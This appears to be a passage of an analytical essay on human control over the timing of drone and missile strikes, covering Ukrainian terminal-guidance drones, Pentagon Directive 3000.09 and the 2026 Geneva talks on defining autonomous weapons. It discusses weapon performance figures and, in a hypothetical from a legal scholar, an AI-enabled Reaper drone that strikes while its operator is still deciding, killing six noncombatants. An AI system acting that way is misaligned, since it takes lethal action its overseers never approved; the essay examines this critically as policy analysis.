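A pilot decides what the small attack drones now flying in Ukraine will attack, whereas the Patriot battery near Karbala very likely fired at a track that nobody had decided to attack. The pilot picks a target on a video screen and locks the drone onto it, and the drone flies the last stretch alone, which engineers call terminal guidance. Jamming often cuts the radio link on the way down, and then the pilot can no longer stop the attack.

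### How a lock works

Most of these are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a pilot uses VGI-9, one of the most common targeting systems. The pilot flies to the area and searches for a target, with an enlarged view in the corner of the screen. If jamming disrupts the signal on the way, cruise control can hold the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. Once the pilot confirms a target and activates the lock, the drone dives at it without further input. While the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the course slightly, for instance toward the thinner armor on a tank.

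A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law does much the same for $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target in the picture and another flies the drone, while a neural network redraws the target's outline as it moves. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a test pilot locks the company's Lupynis-10-TFL-1 onto a moving car and lets go of the control stick, and the onboard computer takes over for the last 500 meters.

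Other makers give different distances. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine to mass produce last mile smart drone system* lists 500 meters for TAF Drones' Last Mile module, or 150 meters if the target is moving. CSIS gives one kilometer for a kit called ZIR. According to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), NORDA Dynamics had extended the range of its Underdog module from 400 meters to 2,000 by the summer of 2025 and had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year.

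The table converts these distances into flight times at 25 meters per second (90 kilometers per hour) toward a stationary target. The last column applies the formula from the first section, assuming that something important changes every ten minutes on average.

| System | Lock distance | Flight time | Chance of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog, early version | 400 m | 16 s | 3% |
| Last Mile and Lupynis | 500 m | 20 s | 3% |
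| ZIR | 1,000 m | 40 s | 6% |
| Underdog, summer 2025 | 2,000 m | 80 s | 12% |

If the operator locks the target when the drone is 500 meters away, the drone hits it in less time than an unguided bomb takes to fall from 6,000 meters, which is about 35 seconds. Unlike the SMASH sight, which delays the shot until it is likely to hit, the drone strikes as soon as it reaches the target.

Unlike a bomb, which lands roughly where the crew aimed it, a drone follows its target. Suppose it locks onto a truck 500 meters ahead that is driving away at 64 kilometers per hour, the top target speed CSIS gives for ZIR. The drone gains about 7 meters on the truck each second, so it needs 69 seconds to catch up, during which the truck drives 1.2 kilometers. An attack that the pilot approved on an open road may therefore end in a village. If the truck were driving toward the drone, they would meet in about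 12 seconds.

### Why armies want it

Russian forces protect valuable equipment with jammers that block radio signals within 200 to 300 meters, and use larger ones to cover wider areas. Hills and buildings can also interrupt the signal as a drone descends. A manually flown drone that loses its link at this point will probably miss.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80% and reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These claims roughly agree, since a unit needs an average of 6.7 drones per hit at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

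The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and officials and with companies that sell the technology, and they include as a hit any strike within a "reasonable radius". A captain in Ukraine's 13th Khartia Brigade told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. But CSIS gives a hit rate of only 30 to 50% even for highly skilled pilots, so the gain could be large even if it is smaller than advertised.

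This is a serious argument for an outnumbered army. A pilot in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* describes hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometers away, and says he could not have reached it without the guidance. As with the SMASH sight, fewer misses also mean less danger to bystanders. At a success rate of 15%, between five and six armed drones fail for every hit, compared with one for every three hits at 75%.

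### Twenty seconds of an attack

The pilot can abort a locked attack only while the link to the drone works. NORDA's test pilot repeatedly locked an unarmed drone onto a moving SUV, took his hands off the controls, and took over again when the drone had almost reached the windshield. The drone turned away each time.

A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Lipa attacked a warehouse in the occupied village of Borysivka in 2025. A surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone team there, and jamming had stopped two earlier attacks with ordinary drones. Lipa's navigator checked the camera picture against a map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa then flipped a switch. His drone, a Bumblebee, lost its signal during the dive but kept going and exploded against an outside wall. It is unclear whether the blast hurt any soldiers.

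An attack can begin like the test and end like the attack at Borysivka. Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto a parked supply truck 500 meters away, and a jammer beside the truck blocks signals within 250 meters. Suppose also that the radio link causes a total delay of two seconds, the lower of CSIS's figures, and that the pilot needs one second to react.

At first the pilot still receives video and can take back control, but the command has to arrive before the drone reaches the jammed zone, ten seconds after the lock. Allowing for three seconds of delay and reaction, the pilot can respond only to things that happen in the first seven seconds.

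After ten seconds the jammer breaks up the pilot's picture. At twelve seconds the driver climbs down, notices the drone and raises his hands. At fifteen seconds a woman on a bicycle stops beside the truck to ask him something. The drone hits the truck at twenty seconds. Without the jammer, the pilot could have responded to anything that happened in the first seventeen seconds, including the actions of the driver and the cyclist. The jammer lengthens the final period, when nobody can respond to new events, from three seconds to thirteen.

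A longer lock distance doesn't necessarily make this worse. If the pilot had locked on from 2,000 meters, the attack would have taken 80 seconds, but the drone would still have spent only the last ten in the jammed zone. The longer range is dangerous when pilots use it to lock on before a hill or a more powerful jammer cuts the link, because nobody may then be watching for a minute or more.

### What the drone can detect

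The tracking software detects changes in the target's position and corrects for wind. It is built to keep the same object in the middle of the picture, and most facts that would lead a pilot to call off the attack do not change that object's outline.

A surrender is the clearest example. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes Russian troops who surrendered in June 2025 to a wheeled drone carrying 138 pounds of explosives. They held up cardboard signs, which worked because people were watching video from drones overhead. If a drone had already locked onto the soldiers and lost its link to the operator, nobody would have read the signs. Engineers could train software to recognize raised hands, but cardboard signs would be harder. Soldiers who learned which signals made a drone turn away might also use them without surrendering.

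A cyclist beside a truck may well be visible to the drone's camera, and recognition software can find people in an image. To spare her, the software would also need a rule about how much harm to bystanders an attack on the truck could justify. Nothing in the published descriptions of these modules suggests they have such a rule.

A drone may follow the wrong target because the software jumps from the right one to something similar nearby, or because the pilot locked onto the wrong one to begin with. NORDA's test did not measure how often the software jumps, because the SUV was in open fields in daylight with no other vehicles nearby. ZIR's software distinguishes tanks and trucks from minivans and civilian cars, so in principle a drone could break off if its lock jumped from a tank to a minivan. But if the pilot locks onto the wrong truck, the software has nothing to compare it with and will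 keep following it. Decoys cause the same problem. CSIS writes that AI helps to identify them, but that they still confuse both software and pilots.

### Jamming as an accidental abort

Before terminal guidance, a drone that lost its link usually crashed or missed. A drone with a locked target continues its attack, so jamming now prevents the pilot from canceling it. The enemy jams most heavily around the positions it most wants to protect, so the pilot loses contact just as the drone gets close enough for its camera to show who is there.

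Along much of the front line, these places are mostly trenches and artillery positions, where a civilian is unlikely to walk past in the last ten seconds. This is less true of the larger drones described in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), which began hitting Russian supply convoys with AI targeting in the spring of 2026. They operate up to around 150 miles from the front, where civilians use the same roads. Some Ukrainian units fly drones on fiber-optic cables, which cannot be jammed, so the pilot keeps control to the end, but the length of the cable limits how far the drone can fly.

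The legal duty to cancel an attack is of little help once the pilot can no longer see the video feed, so precautions have to be taken before the target is locked.

### Munitions sent to search an area

The operator of a locked drone has at least chosen the object it will hit. Other munitions fly to an area and search for something to attack, but this doesn't by itself take the choice away from a person. According to Fortune (2022), the Russian KUB-BLA can circle for up to 30 minutes while its operator watches the video. Some drones of this type carry software that searches for particular kinds of target, but in Fortune's account the operator still decides whether to attack what the software finds.

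In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone that apparently did not need an operator for this exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that operators programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and then choose its final target itself. It had no antenna, so nobody could have stopped it after launch. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), engineers had trained the system to recognize propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building and blew up beside it.

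This account comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and from experts who examined the wreckage. They found terrain images on the drone's small computer and code listing the kinds of objects it should attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs of recovered hardware that the computer was one of its modules. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea.

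People decided to attack a gas station in a city, and that decision explains most of what was wrong with the strike. The computer's choice was narrow by comparison. But circumstances had far longer to change than they would with a locked drone, because the window began at launch. A flight of 30 kilometers at 25 meters per second takes 20 minutes. In the setting that changes every ten minutes on average, the chance of a change during that flight is 86%, compared with 3% for a lock at 500 meters.

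Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign calls the capacity to select targets autonomously "a moral line that should not be crossed". Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that the Geneva draft covers systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. That description fits the Molniya much better than Lipa's Bumblebee. The US definition of an autonomous weapon is similar, and neither establishes how much control a pilot has after the link fails.

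### A strike while the operator is still deciding

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, describes a hypothetical case in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone sends its operators a request to authorize a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone attacks with one second left, and six noncombatants die.

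A locked drone that loses its link also continues without further input from its pilot, but the pilot has already approved the attack. Silence after that means only that nobody has withdrawn the approval, or been able to. The Reaper's operator had approved nothing, and might have been silent because of doubts, because they had not noticed the alert or because they were waiting for a colleague's advice. The drone could not detect which.

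Operators are also most likely to leave a request unanswered when the strike is most doubtful, because they answer easy questions quickly. Suppose a drone sends 100 requests. In 80, the picture is clear and the operator answers in time. In the other 20, the operator runs out of time, but with another minute would have refused ten and approved ten. A drone that fires when it gets no answer will carry out the ten strikes its operator would have refused, while one that holds its fire will miss the ten the operator would have approved. In some battles, soldiers could die because of those missed strikes. But an army that accepts the ten unwanted strikes to prevent this can't also say that an operator approves every attack.

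The Patriot's automatic mode also fires if nobody objects, but someone has chosen that mode and the crew is supposed to know what it does. The Reaper's operator received a request for permission and could reasonably assume that there would be no strike without an answer.

The deadline is also questionable because it came from the drone's own prediction, much as the Patriot computer created the time pressure in the Tornado case. A missile also takes several seconds to reach the ground from a high-flying drone, so one that the Reaper launched with a second left would have landed after the vehicle reached the houses.

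### Control over the weapon's whole life

Trabucco divides a weapon's life into design and development, operational planning, and the attack itself, and argues that people can exercise control at each stage. She therefore thinks that asking whether this operator had meaningful control is the wrong question. Designers set the limits of what the system does, and planners decide whether to use it in a particular place. The display also matters, because an operator may react differently to a 95% chance that the target is an enemy than to a 5% chance that it isn't.

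Her own scenario supports much of this. Whoever programmed the drone to strike if the operator didn't answer made a more important decision than any the operator made in those fifteen seconds. A campaign planner had authorized strikes in remote areas, but at 54 kilometers per hour, a vehicle fifteen seconds from the houses is 225 meters away, which barely counts as remote. The planner could have required a distance of two kilometers. An inquiry that looked only at the operator would miss both mistakes and might blame the one person who was trying to be careful.

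But like the planners in Ekelhof's F-16 example, the designer and the planner could not have known who would be near the target when the attack came. Trabucco doesn't claim that the stages together amount to meaningful control, and she thinks supervision alone probably falls short of it. Many people may therefore have influenced the strike without anyone having controlled it. The operator's position is still worth asking about, as long as the inquiry also covers the other people involved.

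The argument is most useful for drones that lose their link, because the earlier decisions are then the only human control left. A designer could make the drone abort the attack when it loses the signal, but jamming would then be an effective defence again, and armies would have little reason to buy the module. Planners could forbid locked attacks on roads that civilians use. In Ukraine, such limits seem to depend largely on manufacturers and individual units. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* quotes Bondar as saying that Ukraine's military AI policy is a white paper with no legal force.

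A time limit would work without a radio link. The drone could turn away and crash in open ground if it had not hit its target within 30 seconds of the lock. That would still allow an attack on a truck parked 500 meters away, which takes 20 seconds. If the truck were moving and the drone needed 69 seconds to catch it, the limit would end the chase before the truck had gone much more than 500 meters.

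## The Pentagon directive that lists timing among semi-autonomous functions

Ukraine's policy on military AI has no legal force, but the US armed forces have had to follow written rules on autonomy in weapons since 2012. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued them that November as Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In January 2023, the Department of Defense replaced the text with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its glossary lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may automate.

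### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

Under the directive's glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon may, for example, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, choose when to fire, and steer itself to the target in its final approach. These functions are allowed as long as "operator control is retained over the decision to select" the targets. A drone that a pilot has locked onto a truck is therefore semi-autonomous, even if jamming then cuts its link to the pilot.

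The directive in effect treats timing as a detail of execution, and there is a practical case for doing so. If choosing the moment to fire counted as selecting the target, a tank gun that delays a shot by a fraction of a second would be an autonomous weapon, and three senior officials would have to approve it.

The directive does not cover mines, although they can lie in place for years before detonating and their timing is more fully automated than that of any weapon discussed so far. It also excludes unguided munitions, so it might not cover the SMASH sight, which is used to fire ordinary bullets.

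### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define this phrase. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) cites a 2016 statement in which the United States told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how forces use the weapon.

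Delegated timing is also easier to reconcile with judgment than with control. A commander who thinks carefully about an attack before launching it has exercised judgment, even with no way to stop it afterwards. But Roff and Moyes would ask whether anyone could still intervene.

The directive also doesn't require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Horowitz (2025), whose job included updating the directive in 2022, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and experts often cite this nonexistent requirement. But in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defense official maintains that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text supports Horowitz, because it sets out how the department can approve weapons that attack without further human input.

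### What the classification changes

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before forces use it. They check, among other things, that its design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A semi-autonomous weapon does not need this review if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation. Automating the moment of firing does not by itself trigger the review, no matter how long the weapon waits before it fires.

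The directive also exempts some autonomous weapons. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided the weapons target objects and not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to qualify.

The directive sets the same testing requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must try a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behavior and test again after software changes. Lawyers must also review the weapon. Its controls must clearly show operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. That rule addresses the kind of confusion that probably contributed to the Karbala shootdown, where an order to ready the launchers led to a launch.

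Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends largely on what the military intends it to do. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its operator makes the final decision to attack. When used this way, it is semi-autonomous more because of how it is operated than how it is designed. Commanders need approval before switching to a use that requires senior review. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticizes the Pentagon's definitions as imprecise because many existing weapons fit more than one, depending on their mode.

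Outsiders can rarely check how officials apply the definitions. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. A provision reproduced by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

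### Half a second, six hours, eight tanks

Three invented attacks show what the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers.

In the first, a gunner selects an enemy armored vehicle and pulls the trigger, and a computer delays the shot for half a second until the barrel lines up. Calling this weapon semi-autonomous seems right because the gunner chose the target and is still watching it, and very little can change in half a second, even in a busy setting.

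In the second case, an operator at six in the morning selects a military truck parked beside a farmhouse. To spare the family inside, the operator sets a hidden missile launcher to fire once the truck is 200 meters from the house. The launcher keeps its camera on the truck, and the operator leaves. At noon, the soldiers drive away with the family, whom they have agreed to take out of the fighting, and the missile fires when the truck is 200 meters from the house.

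This weapon is also semi-autonomous, because the operator selected one truck and the launcher chose only the moment, as the gunner's computer did. Yet even if important changes happen only once a day on average, the formula in the first section gives a 22% chance of one within six hours. The release condition made matters worse, because the family's departure satisfied it. The definition would still have covered the launcher if it had waited six weeks.

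In the third case, an operator selects a column of eight tanks, and software chooses the order in which a group of drones attacks them. This attack also qualifies as semi-autonomous, because the glossary gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group and allows a semi-autonomous weapon to rank selected targets.

If the drones strike the eight tanks at four-minute intervals, the last tank is hit 28 minutes after the first. The software sets the order, so it determines which crew has no time to surrender and which has nearly half an hour to climb out and do so. If there are only four drones and each tank requires one, the software also selects which four tanks survive, from 70 possible combinations. The operator has approved an attack on the column, but the software determines whether and when each tank is attacked.

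### What else limits the wait

The directive's most relevant limit is in its policy section and applies to both classes. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that weapons will "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" that fits the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. If the operator had meant the attack on the truck only for the early morning, the launcher should have ended the engagement or requested further input by noon.

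But the provision sets no maximum time. An operator who intended the missile to wait all day would comply, and one who never thought about the question would leave the weapon without a time limit. Setting that limit is largely a commander's job. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats limits on time and area as a form of human control that can matter more than last-minute intervention, but concedes that commanders rarely know fully how conditions will change.

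The glossary does not define "engagement", so it is also unclear when the time limit starts. If an engagement begins when the missile leaves the launcher, the provision covers a flight of a few seconds but not the six hours before it. If it begins at activation, as Boulanin and colleagues argue an attack does, the provision covers the whole wait too. The second reading fits better with the requirement to consult an operator before "continuing the engagement", since there is seldom time to consult anyone after a shot. The department could remove the doubt by requiring operators to enter an expiry time whenever a weapon may wait longer than, say, a minute.

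Judged by the definitions alone, the launcher could offer less opportunity to abort than a Patriot battery in automatic mode. By definition, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon must let people stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has no such condition and expressly includes "fire and forget" missiles. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a system's functions, and the department's AI principles call for a way to switch off systems that show unintended behavior. But neither rule requires anyone to keep watching the truck, and the launcher behaves as its operator intended.

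The laws of war still apply to everyone who authorizes or operates the weapon, however the Pentagon classifies it. Those laws would weigh heavily against leaving a missile unattended beside a farmhouse.

When the target is a group, a delay can also undermine the original selection. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Tan thinks it is unclear whether the swarm is allowed to hunt for the tanks one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the drones then broke the law.

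At 30 kilometers per hour, each tank could be up to 10 kilometers away, so the swarm might have to search more than 300 square kilometers. Other tanks of the same model may be in that area. The glossary's definition of "specific target group" excludes a general class of targets or a model of tank, so a swarm that attacked any matching tank would have become autonomous. A long wait can turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one if its targets scatter or mix with similar ones, but not if the weapon keeps a single truck in view.

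### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and annual reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". Applied strictly to AI-enabled weapons, this definition would limit long waits more than the 2023 directive does, because an operator who has left can neither monitor the weapon nor correct it. Such a strict reading is unlikely, because it would also rule out many missiles that nobody can recall after launch.

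Tan argues that the Pentagon should keep its definitions but clarify how tightly bounded a target group must be and how to classify AI systems that plan attacks. The first clarification would help with the scattered tanks but not with the truck, because it is already clear which truck the operator selected.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for a larger change. They say people still apply the directive to individual drones and munitions, while software that directs many of them increasingly decides "when and what to strike". They would count such software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Their proposed definition still depends on target selection, however, so it would exclude a program that only timed attacks on targets chosen by people.

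Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate answer to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons, so better definitions would not satisfy the group. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the department should adopt meaningful human control of AI.

Horowitz is less worried about the text. He told NOTUS that the current version was written to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. A reliable missile is likely to hit the selected truck, but reliability offers no protection when the reasons for hitting the truck have changed, and it makes the missile more likely to kill the family in the back.

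Horowitz also thinks Congress should write the central role of human decisions into law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate version that NOTUS described in June 2026 would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks unless it incorporated "appropriate levels of human judgment". The version did not specify what that judgment would involve, or how soon before an attack someone would have to exercise it.

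## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the place of timing in the definition

The governments that meet in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons have to agree on a definition with their rivals, while the Pentagon can set its own. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The group decides by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 members can block a text over a single phrase. One of the phrases disputed in the group's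 final week concerned weapons for which a person chooses the target but nobody chooses the moment of attack.

### What the Red Cross counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and strikes targets by itself. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains that such a weapon carries a target profile, a general description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of vehicle. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches the profile. This doesn't require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

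The user of such a weapon knows roughly what kind of thing it will attack, but does not choose the particular target or the "precise timing and location of a strike", and probably won't know them in advance. The ICRC concludes that before activating the weapon, commanders must judge whether every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for all the relevant changes they can reasonably foresee. It thinks this is possible only under strict limits.

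Suppose, for illustration, that each strike a weapon could make has a 99% chance of being lawful, independently of the others. If the weapon can make 20 strikes, the chance that all of them are lawful is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If it has to stop after three, the chance is 97%.

A limit on duration helps in a similar way. By the formula in the first section, the chance of a relevant change stays below 5% only if the window is shorter than about 0.051/*r*, where *r* is the average rate of change. A weapon could stay active for up to 37 hours if the relevant facts change once a month on average, 74 minutes if they change once a day, and 31 seconds if they change every ten minutes.

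How quickly a target's legal status can change depends heavily on the target. A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature and will normally still be one the next day. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A person's status can change even faster, since a soldier who surrenders is protected immediately. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature.

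Under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that someone has defined beforehand does not make a weapon autonomous. Automatic timing alone shouldn't either, as long as a person has chosen the target. But the launcher in the previous section, which waited six hours for one particular truck to leave a farmhouse, is hard to classify. The ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with those whose user applies force "to a specific target at a specific time and location". The launcher's operator chose the target but not the time, so the launcher belongs to neither group. The ICRC's main worry, that the facts may change between activation and strike, applies to the launcher as much as to a mine.

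### How the draft gained an exception for chosen targets

The group worked from a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds of talks. The version of December 18, 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as combinations of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon fits this definition even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, so a drone sent out to attack any tank of a certain model is an autonomous weapon.

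By the summer of 2026 the draft definition also excluded a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined the specific target, or group of targets, that it would engage. In the transcript of the meeting on the morning of August 31, part of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), France explains that the text does not cover a weapon if a person does the targeting, though the laws of war still apply to it.

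The exception has a sensible purpose, since without it the definition might cover an ordinary guided missile fired at a ship that an officer has picked out on a screen. But the exception set no limit on how long the weapon could wait after the officer chose the target.

### The argument over "the moment of engagement"

That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Ireland's delegate called the exception a loophole. The longer a system operates and the farther it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes. This is the first section's argument about windows and changing facts, and it had support at the talks. Brazil had already proposed that people also be required to determine when and in what circumstances the attack takes place.

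In den Bosch responded by adding "and the moment of engagement" to the exception. He wanted to deal with systems that lie dormant for a long time after people have set their targets.

Türkiye's delegate explained the effect of the added words most clearly. Under the earlier wording, a system fell outside the definition if people had chosen its target. With the added words, people would also have to choose the time, so fire-and-forget missiles and loitering munitions, which circle while they wait for a target, would count as autonomous weapons. Türkiye opposed the change for that reason. Pakistan read the words the same way and called them the most important improvement in the text.

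Singapore pointed out that nobody can say exactly when a torpedo or missile will reach a moving target. The United Kingdom made the same objection and also mentioned mines, but the exception would not have covered mines, because a soldier who lays one hasn't chosen a specific target. Bangladesh worried that the wording was too weak, because a broad time frame, such as "some time this week", might meet the requirement and still let the machine choose any moment within it. Nigeria feared that the wording would widen the exception, while Türkiye and Pakistan expected the opposite.

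The British delegate proposed "circumstances of engagement" instead, which France, Ukraine and Brazil preferred. South Korea doubted that anyone could determine the precise circumstances on a battlefield either, and suggested "anticipated" circumstances or a general time frame.

The table applies three versions of the exception to four weapons. It assumes each weapon can select targets by itself, because a weapon that can't would not need the exception.

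| Weapon | People choose the target | Target and moment | Target and circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo fired at one ship | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone locked on a truck 500 meters away | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Launcher that waits six hours for one truck | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Probably autonomous |
| Drone that hunts for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

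Only the last version separates the torpedo from the launcher. An officer who fires a torpedo has a fair idea of what the situation will be when it arrives, whereas nobody at six in the morning could know who would be riding in the truck at noon. But "circumstances" is vague, and a government could claim after almost any strike that it had foreseen them. South Korea's time frame would be easier to check. The exception could be restricted to cases where people have chosen the target and set a time limit within which the weapon must strike or stand down. The limit would have to be short, or Bangladesh's objection would apply.

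Singapore also argued that the draft already dealt with time elsewhere, in its limits on the duration and area of operations. But those limits apply only to autonomous weapons, so they would not cover a launcher that the exception removes from the definition. New Zealand seems to have seen the problem, because it asked that the exception not release such systems from other relevant safeguards. France was right that the laws of war apply in any case, but the experts had spent three years trying to spell out what those laws require of a weapon that acts on its own.

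The United States proposed changing a different sentence, the one on preset parameters. The change would have made clear that a weapon can still be autonomous when a person has set "criteria for the system to engage a target". A release condition is such a criterion, so setting one would not by itself take a weapon out of the definition. Japan's delegate thought the proposed wording might be general enough to cover the concerns about time.

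### What counts as a "specific group of targets"

On Friday, September 4, a few hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch stated for the record how the group had understood the definition in paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A class of objects from which the system picks its own targets does not qualify, so a weapon that attacks such a class remains within the definition. The Pentagon's directive makes much the same distinction.

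Some governments had wanted the wording "group of specific targets". Bangladesh argued that this would show that people had determined every target in the group. In den Bosch said he had deliberately avoided it because it would treat the members as individual targets and make the word "group" superfluous. Without it, people can choose a formation without choosing each tank and leave the rest to software, as with the column of eight tanks in the previous section.

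His explanation did not mention the moment or the circumstances of engagement. Türkiye, which had opposed the timing test on Monday, raised no objection to paragraph 25 that day. Both facts suggest that the group had dropped the test, though neither proves it. Without the test, a weapon does not count as autonomous if a person picks the target, even if the machine has no time limit for striking it.

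The delegates stopped the clock that evening, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report is dated Friday, but Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on it on Saturday.

### The adopted definition and its critics

The legal scholar Aurel Sari analyzes the adopted wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that kills, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

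Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In den Bosch considered the new phrase a simpler way to say the same thing, but Sari doubts this. A missile needs its launcher, and engineers design the two to fit together. But in a military network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may check it and any of several weapons may fire, and the combination changes from one attack to the next. Sari thinks the looser wording could cover sensors and software that only might contribute to an attack, and could oblige governments to give them the legal review required for new weapons. He doesn't think a broad definition is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether the group intended one this broad.

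Under the Geneva wording, a program that only schedules strikes would not be an autonomous weapon on its own, because it does not select targets. It could be part of one if it works with other programs that do.

China had wanted to limit the definition to systems designed primarily to kill people. In den Bosch replied that designers' intentions are a poor guide, citing the 88-millimeter gun of the Second World War, which was built to shoot at aircraft but proved excellent against tanks. The definition classifies systems by what they can do.

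However, the exception for chosen targets depends on how the weapon is used, much as the Pentagon's classification does. An outside inspector could examine a drone and still not know whether the rules for autonomous weapons had applied to its last attack.

### Limits on duration and a way to switch the weapon off

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to secure it. States should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its mission parameters without a person. States should also ensure that they can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it destroys or disables itself.

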